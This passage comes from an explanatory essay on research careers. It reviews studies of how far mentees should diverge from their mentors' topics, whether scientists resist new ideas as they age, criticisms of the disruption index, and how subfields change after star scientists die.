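If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, the curve rises to a peak at L = −b₁/(2b₂) and then falls. They found this inverted U in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. Mentees at a moderate distance from the mentor had the most impact, and those very close or very far away had less. The other factors included the length of the mentee's career, the mentee's productivity and the mentor's own citations.

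Using citations to measure both distance and success can mislead. A paper that few people cite has few links to other papers, so it may appear far from all of them. Unsuccessful mentees could then look distant only because few people cited their papers, and the curve would fall even if their choice of topic had no effect on their success.

Xing and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only titles and abstracts. They used a language model trained on scientific papers to convert each text into a list of numbers, then calculated how far the mentee's texts were from the mentor's. The inverted U appeared again in all three fields. This is the most convincing part of the study, because being cited doesn't change a paper's abstract.

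They suggest that mentees who go too far lose access to the mentor's contacts and resources. Such mentees may also face the "pivot penalty", the tendency of papers far from an author's earlier work to receive fewer citations. Physics World's *The secret to academic success* describes a similar result for a single career step, where a moderate change of topic between the doctorate and the first postdoctoral job was associated with greater later success. Holme, one of the researchers, explained that such a change widens a scientist's perspective without requiring them to learn a whole new subject.

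The curve is an average, and individual careers vary widely around it, so a mentee at the best distance could still easily have a disappointing career. The full regressions explain about 20% of the variation in impact in chemistry and neuroscience and 16% in physics. Those figures include the contributions of productivity, career length and the mentor's citations, so topic divergence alone must explain less.

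### Joint papers and shared collaborators

Moving away from a mentor's topics is different from moving away from the mentor's colleagues. In chemistry and neuroscience, Xing and colleagues found that mentees who wrote more papers with their mentor after the first five years had less long-term impact. In physics, mentees who wrote more papers with their mentor during the first five years had less impact. But in all three fields, mentees who shared more collaborators with their mentor had more impact.

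A shared collaborator can bring skills, data and contacts without making readers wonder whether the mentor had the idea. This is a plausible reason for the difference, but the joint papers may also be a result of failure rather than a cause. A scientist whose own projects are failing might go back to the mentor's because only those are still producing papers.

Mentees in the biosciences show a similar pattern. In *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026) examined 239,931 mentor-mentee pairs and counted the mentees' papers in 6,847 heavily cited journals. Mentees who published in these journals during training had typically collaborated closely with their mentor, but close collaboration was associated with fewer such papers afterwards. Mentees who later kept up the working relationships formed through their joint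 papers with the mentor tended to publish more in these journals, which was the most stable positive association in the study.

### Why it can pay to stay close at first

A young scientist who needs a grant in the next few years may do better by staying fairly close to the mentor's research. Ding, Liu and colleagues, in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance*, followed 11,289 US biomedical scientists who had trained in 5,632 labs between 1985 and 2009 and later ran their own. Over their first ten years of independence, scientists whose research overlapped heavily with their adviser's were more likely than those with less overlap to win R01 grants, the US National Institutes of Health's standard awards for independent projects. They also published more papers and received more citations.

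Ding and colleagues suggested that overlap might help students because advisers pass on more tacit knowledge when the two work on similar things, or because students benefit from the adviser's reputation. Overlap could also hurt students if reviewers doubted their independence or if they had to compete with their advisers. Since overlap was associated with better results, the benefits seem to have outweighed the harms. Tests with advisers of different status and fields at different stages of development suggested that tacit knowledge explained the benefits better than reputation did.

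In another version of the study, with 15,271 scientists, Ding and colleagues used the dates on which advisers received major awards. Overlap with the adviser's research became less valuable to students after an award, whereas it should have become more valuable if those students were mainly benefiting from the adviser's fame. A likely reason is that people give even more of the credit for a shared topic to an adviser who has become famous, although the results don't establish this.

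That version found only weak evidence that overlap increased scientific impact. Neither version found any relationship between overlap and the disruption index, so by that disputed measure, staying close did not seem to make early work less original. The evidence linking overlap to better funding is therefore stronger than the evidence linking it to better research. A grant committee may also favour overlap because an applicant who has already done similar work is more likely to finish the project.

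Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that the value of staying close to one's training topics changes over time. Mentees who kept more of those topics in the first three years after training later published more in heavily cited journals. When Zeng and colleagues measured topic continuity over longer periods, the association was less favourable. They interpret this as a sign that successful scientists broaden their research later.

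Ma and colleagues compared students of different kinds of mentor, so the ten-year reversal they found is not direct evidence that students who stayed close to a given mentor did better early and worse later.

### Learning from two mentors

Many scientists have one mentor for the doctorate and another for postdoctoral work, so moving away from one can mean moving towards the other. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 people in the life sciences who had both kinds of mentor. They compared the words in trainees' and mentors' abstracts, leaving out joint papers so that shared articles wouldn't make a trainee look similar to a mentor.

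Liénard and colleagues mainly measured success by whether a trainee later trained at least one person, which in the life sciences usually requires a stable research position. Trainees were more likely to succeed if their doctoral and postdoctoral mentors did dissimilar work and if their own work was similar to each mentor's. For instance, someone might study hearing with a doctoral mentor and statistical modelling with a postdoctoral one, and then build statistical models of hearing. Liénard and colleagues call this intellectual synthesis.

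The postdoctoral mentor seemed to matter more than the doctoral mentor. In the model that combined many influences, similarity to the postdoctoral mentor still helped predict who stayed in research, but similarity to the doctoral mentor added so little that Liénard and colleagues dropped it from the model. They also tested whether trainees succeeded because they had moved to a more prolific mentor or a more thriving area, and found no evidence for either explanation.

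If we measured only how far these trainees moved from their doctoral mentors, we could easily miss a second mentor's influence. The person who models hearing would seem to have moved partly away from the doctoral mentor, but was drawing on another mentor's expertise the whole time. Some of the benefit of moderate divergence may come from combining what two mentors know, although Xing and colleagues did not test this directly.

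Combining different kinds of expertise can be risky. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Those with intellectually diverse doctoral supervisors were more likely to train many students, but also more likely to train none. Wuestman and colleagues call this a "high-risk, high-gain strategy", because attempts to combine unrelated expertise often fail. Timing may partly explain why this differs from Liénard and colleagues' result. Two supervisors can pull a doctoral student in different directions at once, whereas a postdoctoral researcher has finished learning from one mentor before starting with the next.

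### Breaking away and diverging moderately

Ma and colleagues say that mentees succeed most when they break away from their mentor's topics, while Xing and colleagues recommend moderate divergence. These findings can be reconciled because Ma and colleagues' main regressions fit a straight line to topic dissimilarity, which can show whether success generally rises with distance but not whether it peaks. If most mentees stay closer to their mentor's topics than is best, the line will slope upwards even if the few who go furthest do badly.

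A mentee can also take up new topics without giving up the mentor's. The former chemistry student who works on catalysts, batteries, solar cells and water purification has kept two of the mentor's topics and added two new ones. If catalysts and batteries were the student's only topics during training, the student would get the highest possible score on Zeng and colleagues' measure of continuity, because it counts how many old topics reappear and ignores how many new ones the student adds.

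Successful mentees usually seem to keep some connection with the mentor's area but do much of their best work outside its centre, moving outwards over many years. It remains unclear how far it is best to move in a particular field. Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin (2024), in *Research independence*, compared the thesis abstracts of 42,630 French doctoral students with their supervisors' publications. Among those who began academic careers, students with more independent thesis topics published more papers but received fewer citations. More independent students had worse career outcomes in engineering and in medicine, biology and chemistry, but better ones in mathematics and physics.

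A mathematician needs little equipment to follow an unusual idea, while a biologist who leaves the supervisor's area may need different animals, instruments and collaborators. That could explain part of the variation, but not why physics resembles mathematics, since many physicists also depend on expensive equipment. The French results cover only the start of a career, and a thesis topic that looks like a mistake after five years may look better after thirty.

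### The people who left

Xing and colleagues included only scientists with at least 20 articles, and their regressions covered careers of at least 30 years. They acknowledge that they can't count mentees who tried to become independent early and then left academia. This survivorship bias could make moving away from a mentor look more rewarding than it is.

In a hypothetical group of 200 students, 100 stay close to their mentors and 100 move away. After 30 years, 60 of those who stayed close are still publishing, with an average of 1,000 citations each, compared with 20 of those who moved away, with an average of 2,000. Comparing only these survivors would suggest that moving away doubles a scientist's impact. But if the students who left academia are counted as having no citations, those who stayed close average 600 and those who moved away average 400.

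*Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for the size of a mentor's research group. Mentees from larger groups performed better if they stayed in academia, but they were less likely to stay. Anyone who looked only at established scientists would see the better performance and miss the people who had left.

Studies that include leavers help show whether divergence has the same problem. The French data cover students whether or not they entered academia, and those with more independent thesis topics were more likely to begin an academic career overall, though not in engineering or physics. This is some evidence against at least the extreme form of the imagined case. However, independent students also tended to have supervisors with low-impact research, small networks and no joint papers with the student. Some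 of these students may have been independent because their supervisor offered little help, and those who coped well may have been unusually determined.

Liénard and colleagues also included people who left, since 60% of their trainees had trained nobody. Their results support staying close to the postdoctoral mentor during training. But their data came from the Academic Family Tree, which is incomplete, so some people listed without trainees may have trained several. Others had good research careers in companies, where they were unlikely to supervise doctoral students.

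If people who move very far from their mentors are especially likely to leave, those who stay will be unusually good, and including the people who left should make the curve fall even more steeply at that end. The best distance would then be closer to the mentor than Xing and colleagues' results suggest. If close followers leave more often, because hiring committees want evidence of independence, the best distance could be further away.

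### Does divergence cause success?

None of these studies assigned research topics at random, so good judgment could explain both a student's success and their distance from the mentor. Students with good judgment may notice promising problems that their mentors have missed, and may be better at persuading mentors and funders to let them work on those problems. Controlling for productivity or the mentor's citations doesn't rule this out, because neither measures how well a student could choose problems before leaving the mentor's topics.

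A test comparable to Waldinger's study of the dismissed professors would need something that pushed some students, but not other similar ones, away from their mentor's topics. For example, a lab might lose access to an instrument, forcing its students to find new problems while students in a similar lab carried on. But the first lab's students would lose a useful instrument as well as a topic, and researchers would have to separate the two effects.

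Citation counts may also rank a mentee who left for a fashionable area above one who chose an important problem that few people were ready to work on. Xing and colleagues note that their method tends to overlook work that receives few citations but proves important much later.

Moderate divergence should therefore not be a target in itself. A student who can't yet tell good problems from bad ones would gain little by copying the distance that successful scientists keep from their mentors, and would lose some of the mentor's help. Similarly, moving an AI a fixed distance from the human experts it is anchored to would not give it the judgment that led the best mentees to move away from their mentors.

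## Do scientists resist new ideas more as they age?

By mid-career, most scientists have their own judgment, however much a mentor once influenced them. The claim about age associated with Planck is that they then become steadily harder to persuade. The earliest tests measured whether younger scientists had been quicker to accept an idea that eventually prevailed.

Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978), in *Planck's Principle*, worked out when British scientists accepted that species evolve. Most had done so by 1869, and among them, age in 1859 had no relation to how quickly they accepted it. The small minority who still rejected the idea after 1869 were almost ten years older, on average, than those who had accepted it.

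Hektoen International, which describes the study as following the written opinions of 78 scientists, reports that age had no influence. That is slightly too strong, because a comparison among converts leaves out the scientists who never converted, for whom age seems to have mattered. Still, the result fits poorly with Planck's remark elsewhere that "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul", since most of these scientists changed their minds within about a decade.

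*Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (Diamond, 1980) examined the adoption of cliometrics, then a new approach that used economic theory and statistics to answer historical questions. Among 117 economic historians, year of birth predicted who was a cliometrician, but it explained less than 10% of the variation. In an ordinary regression, that would mean a correlation of no more than about 0.3.

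Even this small effect may have little to do with ageing, because a study of one idea at one time can't separate the effects of growing older from those of having trained earlier. A historian born in 1940 could have learned cliometrics as a student, while one born in 1910 would have had to learn it in mid-career.

Diamond had also tested Planck's principle on the theory of marginal utility, which economists developed around 1871, but judged the test to be of questionable value. One reason was that the economists listed as accepting the theory were between 4 and 34 years old in 1871, so hardly any were old enough to be set in their ways.

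All these cases involve ideas that were eventually accepted. If older scientists ever suppressed a good idea completely, studies like these would miss it. But they also don't count older scientists' resistance to the many new ideas that turned out to be wrong.

### Why older geologists moved first

Peter Messeri's *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988) found that geologists' response to plate tectonics directly contradicts Planck's principle. Plate tectonics holds that the Earth's crust consists of large plates that slowly move. Until the 1960s, most geologists believed that the crust did not move sideways, and they had been openly hostile to Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1920s. Accepting plate tectonics required them to give up that belief.

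Messeri used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to date when each began to assume in their work that the crust moves. The few who did so by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who hadn't. For those who switched in 1964, the gap was 23 years. In 1966 and 1967, new findings about the sea floor, the Earth's magnetism and earthquakes persuaded many geologists. The age gap then shrank and eventually reversed, so later converts tended to be younger.

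Messeri's explanation is that the risk of accepting a theory changes over time. While most of a field considers it absurd, supporting it can damage a career, and established scientists can better withstand the damage. Once the theory is respectable, the risk is small, and younger scientists move faster because they have less invested in the alternative. As an example of the early risk, Smithsonian Magazine's *When continental drift was considered pseudoscience* reports that older geologists warned newcomers for decades that any interest in continental drift would doom their careers.

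Chemists seem to have adopted Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory in a similar order. Messeri describes McCann's study of papers from 1760 to 1795, which found that older authors were less likely overall to use the new theory. But the first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier, and younger chemists did not become more likely than older ones to adopt the theory until after 1785.

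McCann also argued that British chemists of all ages were slower to convert because the British community was growing older while the French one was growing younger. If so, a young chemist's openness depended partly on the ages of other chemists in the community.

The early averages in geology come from a small number of people, so a few bold senior figures could have produced them. Even so, Messeri's account explains why the age gap reversed when the evidence improved, which a simple age effect can't. It also implies that either age group could look more open-minded in a survey of support for a new theory, depending on the year.

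According to Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents*, plate tectonics went from the fringe to general acceptance in about ten years, too fast for a new generation to have replaced the old one. Mercier (2014) argues in *Planck's Cynical View Of Scientific Change* that this is normal. Joseph Priestley is famous for rejecting Lavoisier's chemistry until his death, but Mercier considers him very much an exception.

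Mercier also defends some of the people who were slow to accept new ideas. Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun did not initially fit the data much better than its rivals, and it could not explain why nobody feels the Earth moving, so it was reasonable to wait for better arguments. This is a useful correction to Planck, but the claim that scientists convert when the arguments are good is hard to test if we judge the arguments by who converted.

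### Following millions of careers

*Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (Cui, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines how scientists' papers change over their careers, instead of choosing a famous theory to study. This comes closer to testing the age claim than comparing people of different ages in a single year. The data cover 12.5 million scientists with at least three publications each between 1960 and 2020 (Steimer, 2026, *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*). Academic age is the number of years since a scientist's first publication.

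They found that the average age of the works a scientist cites rises by about one month for each year of the career, which they call the nostalgia effect. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), an earlier preprint by three of them, reported a similar rate. Among 1.1 million scientists with careers of at least 20 years, it found that the average age of cited works rose from eight years at the start of the career to twelve after four decades.

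Is a month a year a lot? A scientist who cited exactly the same papers for 40 years would see the average reference age rise by twelve months every year, from eight years to 48. The actual rise, to twelve, is what we would get if the scientist froze only a tenth of the reference list and kept the rest as current as a beginner's:

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 48 = 12

Real reference lists are less clear-cut. The share of references at least ten years old rose from 25% to 40%, which suggests a broader shift towards older work. But most of what an older scientist cites is clearly not left over from graduate school.

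In the preprint, Cui and colleagues found that scientists' references aged faster than those of the literature as a whole in every field they examined, so the overall trend toward citing older work can't fully explain the drift either. Mathematicians cited the oldest work (about 13 years old on average) and computer scientists the newest (about seven). Scientists whose most-cited paper came in the first five years of their careers drifted faster than those whose most-cited paper came after year 20, perhaps because early success gives people a reputation to maintain.

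Scientists' citations also reflect their attachment to work from their early years. According to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, the paper a scientist cites most often over a career typically came out about two years before the scientist's own first paper, roughly when the scientist was in training and learning what a good result in the field looks like. Lingfei Wu, one of the researchers, says people settle on "a certain kind of idea or taste" and keep to it.

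However, some of the older citations in young scientists' papers reflect other people's preferences. When the researchers compared preprints with the published versions of the same papers, they found that older reviewers pushed younger authors to cite older work. Senior members of a research group had a similar effect on their younger colleagues.

Of Cui and colleagues' other two measures, novelty rose with academic age and disruption fell. Novelty is high when a paper cites combinations of earlier work that rarely appear together. Disruption is supposed to show that a paper has replaced older ideas. Wu's summary is that "aging people are not less creative, they are just creative differently," because they know more and have more to combine.

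### What the disruption index counts

To calculate a paper's disruption index, we take all the later papers that cite it or any of the works in its reference list, and sort them by what they cite:

- *i* is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- *j* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- *k* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

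The index is then

D = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

Suppose that, of ten later papers, five cite only the new paper, two cite it along with its references, and three cite only the references. Then D = (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3. The index runs from −1 to +1. As Curry and Waltman (2026) explain in *Disruption eruption*, it rests on the intuitive assumption that a paper has apparently broken with the work it built on if people cite the paper without also citing that work.

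Cui and colleagues studied 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. In all seven broad fields they examined, the probability of writing a paper in the top 10% on the disruption index fell sharply with career age. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, quote this result but reject the conclusion that older scientists are less likely to overturn established ideas. They argue that it shows only that younger and older researchers cite earlier work differently.

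One of their objections is that the index ignores how many citations a paper has. If only three later papers are involved, and two cite the new paper alone while the third also cites its references, then D = (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Nobody would call this a revolution, yet the score is higher than the 0.3 in the example above. A paper with 3,000 citations divided in the same proportions would get the same score.

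The score also depends on which works the paper cites. Suppose the paper with a score of 0.3 had also cited a famous textbook. Three of the five later papers that had cited only the new paper also cite the textbook, as do 20 papers on other subjects. Now *i* is 2, *j* is 5 and *k* is 23, so D = (2 − 5)/30 = −0.1. The paper's score has changed from disruptive to the opposite, though its ideas are the same.

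If older scientists cite more of the classics that everyone else also cites, their disruption scores will tend to fall for that reason alone. The decline in disruption with age could then partly be a second measurement of the nostalgia effect.

### Iraq and Nigeria

Cui and colleagues reported that countries with younger scientists, such as China and India, produce more disruptive work than countries with older ones, such as the United States and the United Kingdom. Their chart labelled only some countries. Larrègue and Gingras redrew it from the same data, added the missing names, and found Iraq and Nigeria at the top, with positive scores for 57.5% and 56% of their articles. India was 26th with 34.3%, and China was 66th with 26.9%.

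Age can't explain these differences, because the average academic age was between 5.2 and 5.5 years in Iraq, Nigeria and China. Either Iraqi and Nigerian scientists make breakthroughs at twice the rate of Chinese scientists, which nobody in the dispute believes, or the index measures something other than breakthroughs.

Larrègue and Gingras suggest two possible reasons for the high scores. The scores may partly reflect the circumstances of small or underfunded research systems, since the ten highest-scoring countries averaged 2,608 authors and the ten lowest-scoring averaged 40,348. Scientists in some countries may also cite local work that suits local problems instead of the standard international references. Later papers from elsewhere would rarely cite that work, so the index would register a break with the past. Neither explanation is well established. Across all the countries, the correlation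 between the number of authors and the share of disruptive articles was only −0.20, so the size of a research system accounts for about 4% of the variation.

The ranking is a serious problem for comparing countries, but less so for comparing scientists of different ages in the same field, because many national differences in publishing would affect young and old alike. However, that reasoning holds only if scientists' referencing habits stay the same over their careers, and the nostalgia effect shows that they change.

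Other researchers have criticized the index for other reasons. Larrègue and Gingras cite work showing that it did not match scientists' own assessments of their papers, and other work that traced some results to faults in the data. In *Meta Morsels 3*, Curry (2026) quotes Vincent Larivière, who advises people to "run away from single numbers all the time".

*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) recalculated the age pattern with several related indices, allowing papers at least ten years to collect citations. Every index declined with academic age, most strongly the ones closest to the disruption index. The decline is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one formula. This doesn't answer Larrègue and Gingras's objection, though, because all the indices depend on the same kind of citation data.

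Wang (王, 2026), in *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*, describes an October 2026 study of about 206,000 scientists with careers of more than 40 years. Highly disruptive papers became rarer as careers went on, but the chance of writing one that stayed disruptive, rather than soon being displaced by later work, rose from about 1% at the start to about 2.2% after 40 years.

That might mean that experienced scientists choose problems with more lasting importance. Their papers might also stay in circulation because the scientists are famous, which the researchers themselves suggest as one explanation. Balazs Aczel noted that a young scientist with a disruptive idea may invite a senior one to be a co-author. Readers can't tell from the list of authors who had the idea. The new measure also starts by selecting papers with a high disruption index, so anyone who rejects the index has to reject this more flattering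 result too.

### The end of mandatory retirement

Until 1994, American colleges and universities could require professors to retire at 70. Cui and colleagues used the end of this rule to test whether older scientists make a country's research rely more on older work. They compared the age of references in American papers with that in papers from the United Kingdom, where no such change occurred, and concluded that ending mandatory retirement caused a sustained shift towards older literature in the United States.

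The shift was small. Larrègue and Gingras point out that the estimates were statistically significant only for 1998 and 1999, when the relative difference was about 0.3 years, or less than four months. A delayed effect isn't suspicious in itself, because the number of professors over 70 would have grown gradually. But the comparison ended in 1999, so it could not show whether the difference lasted.

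Larrègue and Gingras therefore extended the series. In the data source Cui and colleagues used, references had been getting older in both countries since long before 1994, with no visible break in that year. A modest gap between the countries began to open around 1989, so the 1994 change in the law can't have caused it. In another database, Web of Science, the gap did not appear. References in papers from 1995 to 2024 averaged 10.0 years old in the United States and 9.9 in the United Kingdom.

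They also note that the American and British series have a correlation of 0.97. This adds little, since two steadily rising series will be highly correlated even if the gap between them slowly widens. The timing is a stronger argument and is enough to make the causal claim doubtful. France, Germany and Switzerland still have mandatory retirement for professors, and none of them scores higher than the United States on disruption. Larrègue and Gingras don't trust those scores, but Cui and colleagues do, so the comparison counts against Cui and colleagues' interpretation.

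None of this affects the finding that individual scientists' references age by a month a year. People over 70 write a small share of a country's papers, so retiring some professors at 70 could make no detectable difference to the country's average even if that finding is correct.

### Findings that don't depend on the index

Reference age requires only the dates of the cited works, so the nostalgia effect holds whether or not the disruption index is valid. The finding that scientists' favourite references date from around the start of their careers doesn't depend on the index either. In the preprint, Cui and colleagues also used keywords to track the topics of more than 566,000 scientists. As their careers went on, scientists repeated a larger share of their own topics from one year to the next, until the share levelled off. They also worked on fewer of the topics then popular in their fields,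 though that isn't necessarily bad judgment.

Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya looked for evidence in the wording of biomedical papers rather than in citations. They searched for terms that had recently entered the literature and checked how long the authors had been active. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, which Diverse Education describes, they report that scientists earlier in their careers were more likely, on average, to try out newer ideas in their papers.

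This is compatible with the rise in novelty that Cui and colleagues found. Their measure counts unusual combinations of ideas, however old the ideas are, while Packalen and Bhattacharya looked for the use of new ideas. A senior biologist who connects two literatures from the 1990s would score well on Cui and colleagues' measure and badly on Packalen and Bhattacharya's.

The evidence that older scientists actively oppose new ideas is weaker. James Evans, who also worked on the 2026 article, told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". The preprint's evidence for this comes from a program that sorted 236 million citations by purpose. The share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15% over 30 years of a career, and scientists were more likely to criticize younger people's work.

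But the program counted any citation as critical if it compared or contrasted two pieces of work. A chemist who writes that a new method gives a slightly lower yield than an older one would be counted, although that isn't fighting. For the later work, Cui and colleagues had people label 20,000 citations, using a stricter definition that required the author to challenge or question the cited work or take a different view. This deals with much of the labelling problem.

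Evidence that older scientists criticize new work more often doesn't show that their criticism is unreasonable. Scientists with 30 years of results have more findings of their own that new papers can contradict, and more knowledge to help them spot mistakes. To show that older scientists resist new ideas too much, researchers would have to check whether their criticisms turned out to be wrong more often than those of younger scientists.

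### Changing one's mind and changing one's work

A geologist in 1970 might fully accept plate tectonics and keep mapping the mountain range she had been mapping since 1950. She would still cite surveys from the 1950s because they would be the best descriptions of the rocks. Her references would make her look like a clear case of nostalgia, even though she had given up one of the basic beliefs of her profession.

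A scientist can also cite recent work while resisting new ideas. Albert Einstein spent much of his later career criticizing quantum mechanics, and Cui and colleagues treat him as a model of the ageing scientist. But critics have to read and cite the theory they criticize, so someone who did this every year would have recent references even if their views never changed.

The historical studies don't all measure belief either. Hull, Tessner and Diamond recorded whether scientists accepted evolution. Messeri recorded when geologists started to work within the new framework, so a geologist who quietly accepted it but kept to old projects would have counted as a holdout. Diamond's study of economic history recorded whether people did cliometrics, so an older historian who admired the new methods but had never learned statistics would also have counted as a holdout.

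Older scientists are probably less resistant to new ideas than their choice of methods suggests. A scientist of 30 who spends two years learning a method can use it for decades, while one of 63 might have only a few years left to use it. The older scientist may rationally decide not to learn the method and still believe it is the future of the field. Machine-learning researchers faced the same kind of choice when neural networks took over after 2012.

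Scientists' beliefs are connected to what they work on. People who never use a new idea have fewer chances to discover that it works, and those who keep citing the same papers may gradually stop noticing what contradicts them. But the evidence that age affects scientists' work is much stronger than the evidence that it affects their beliefs. In studies of the acceptance of major theories, age has had a weak or changing effect, and most scientists have accepted the theory within a decade or so. Studies of what scientists cite and work on have found a slow drift towards familiar things with age, consistent across fields.

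Age may not be the main cause of that drift. In the preprint, scientists who worked with younger collaborators, moved to new institutions or took up new topics cited more recent work than those who did not. *The Longevity of Innovation* similarly found that scientists who kept exploring new fields made innovative contributions throughout their careers, while those who stayed specialized became less innovative with age. More curious scientists may be more likely to make such moves, so changing universities may not by itself keep someone open to new ideas. But if ageing itself fixed people's judgment, the pattern probably wouldn't vary so much with how they had spent their careers.

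How senior scientists use their influence may matter more to a research field than whether they can be persuaded. A geologist who accepted plate tectonics could still ask every young author whose paper she reviewed to cite the surveys of the 1950s, and could prefer to fund proposals about mountains she knew. Studies of what happens when star scientists die can detect this kind of influence, which tests of individual belief miss.

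## What happens to a field when its leading scientist dies?

To estimate what a field would do without its leading scientists, Azoulay and colleagues compared subfields whose stars died with similar subfields whose stars lived on. They drew the stars from 12,935 life scientists, about 5% of the relevant workforce, who stood out for their funding, citations, patents or honours. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants, at a median age of 61.

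Ira Herskowitz, a biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. From 1998 to 2002 he was last author on 12 papers, and in the life sciences the last place goes to the head of the lab. One, published in *Science* in 1998, was about the genes yeast cells use to form spores. PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, has an algorithm that finds similar articles by comparing titles, abstracts and subject keywords. It returned 72 articles for the yeast paper, and Azoulay and colleagues treated these as one subfield. They used his other 11 papers to define 11 more subfields in the same way. The algorithm ignores citations and co-authorship, so a subfield could include people who had never worked with Herskowitz or cited him.

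These subfields are far smaller than what scientists usually call a field. The 452 stars had 3,076 of them, and the average one contained about 76 papers when its star died.

To find comparison subfields, Azoulay and colleagues looked for papers from the same journal and year whose last author was a star who was still alive. The two stars had to be within five years in age, and the two papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations. Ten papers matched the yeast paper. One, by Alan Perelson, was about how the hepatitis C virus behaves in the body. Perelson had finished his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. He could work on a different topic because the comparison was only meant to show how a subfield usually develops around a prominent paper by a star. The same algorithm then produced 31,142 comparison subfields, and each took the death year of the dead star it was matched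 with.

The comparison is essential because subfields tend to grow and then fade, so a decline after a star's death isn't necessarily caused by it. On average, publishing in the stars' subfields peaked about two years before the death and then declined. The comparison subfields followed the same path but declined faster. When Azoulay and colleagues report growth after a death, they mean growth relative to the comparison subfields, even though the average subfield was shrinking.

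Suppose outsiders' papers fell from 1,000 to 500 across the comparison subfields, and from 1,000 to 543 across the subfields that lost a star. The estimated effect of the deaths would be an 8.6% increase (543 ÷ 500 = 1.086). The actual calculation also adjusts for the calendar year, the age of each subfield and permanent differences between subfields.

This method assumes that the two groups would have continued to develop alike if nobody had died. They did develop alike in the years before the deaths, which supports the assumption. Sudden deaths make a cleaner test, because a star with a long illness might have prepared successors. Outsiders' papers increased after both the 185 sudden deaths and the 229 deaths that followed a long illness.

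### Fewer papers from collaborators, more from outsiders

After a star's death, papers in the subfield by the star's coauthors fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. These are average differences over all the years after the death, though Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) describes them as yearly changes.

Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so their decline had little effect on the total:

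0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5%

Azoulay and colleagues directly estimate that the total number of papers rose by 5.2%, but the margin of error includes zero, so the total may not have changed. Outsiders wrote more of the papers, and collaborators wrote fewer. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) followed the same pattern. Those linked to outsiders' papers rose by about 12%, and those linked to collaborators' papers fell by about 23%.

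An increase of 8.6% is small in absolute terms. Outsiders published an average of 3.3 papers a year in each subfield, so the increase amounts to roughly one extra paper every three or four years. Across all the subfields of a typical star, that would be about two a year. The effect grew with time, though, and it was much larger for papers that went on to be highly cited:

| Citation rank among all papers of the same year | Change in outsiders' papers |
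|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes for papers below the 75th percentile are too small to distinguish from zero. So the deaths seem to have increased the number of important papers but not the number of unimportant ones. Part of this could be because a paper that takes a method from one field into another can collect citations from both.

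The result for highly cited papers is also more robust. In a 2015 draft of the study, Azoulay and colleagues found that the overall rise came mostly after anticipated deaths, which are a weaker test than sudden ones. But the number of outsiders' papers in the top 1% rose by around 40% after both kinds of death.

Azoulay and colleagues could identify only authors who were on the faculty of a US medical school or held NIH grants, so they would usually have counted a paper by a star's former co-author in Germany as an outsider's. If such co-authors also published less after the star's death, the true increase among outsiders was slightly larger than 8.6%.

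### Newcomers to the subfield

After a star scientist died, the growth in the star's subfield came largely from people who had published little or nothing there before. Azoulay and colleagues found this by calculating what share of each author's earlier papers belonged to the subfield. The star's established competitors hardly contributed, although they already knew the problems and were the obvious candidates to take over.

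These newcomers were typically ordinary researchers with some experience who had moved from another subject, rather than Planck's new generation. Only about 1% of the papers in the subfields came from scientists publishing for the first time. In the 2015 draft, papers by teams with an average career age above 16 years increased about as much as papers by younger teams. Most of the increase came from people who were not part of the scientific elite at the time.

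The number of their papers on topics close to the star's own work rose by about 12%, while the number on more distant topics didn't rise. Papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield rose by 14%, while those that cited some didn't rise. The new papers also tended to cite more recent work. It is as if someone who had studied spores in bacteria took up Herskowitz's question about yeast, using the methods and literature of bacteriology.

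The number of newcomers' papers that didn't cite the star rose by 16%, but the number that did also rose, by 8%, so some newcomers were building on the star's results.

Azoulay and colleagues also applied the disruption index and found no sign that the new papers had radically displaced earlier work. This is weak evidence because of the index's problems, but it fits what the papers were about. In the 2015 draft, they answered the question in their title, whether science advances one funeral at a time, with "Sort of." Azoulay says "It's not a revolution" in the American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019). Other researchers have overstated the study's findings. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) credits it with "empirically confirming" Planck's claim, and Kelty, Baten and colleagues (2023), in *Don't follow the leader*, take it to show that paradigm shifts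 follow the sudden deaths of superstars.

### Why had outsiders stayed away?

Few of these stars were in a position to keep people out of their field by rejecting grant applications and papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications, and another three edited journals. Leaving these six out of the analysis hardly changed the results.

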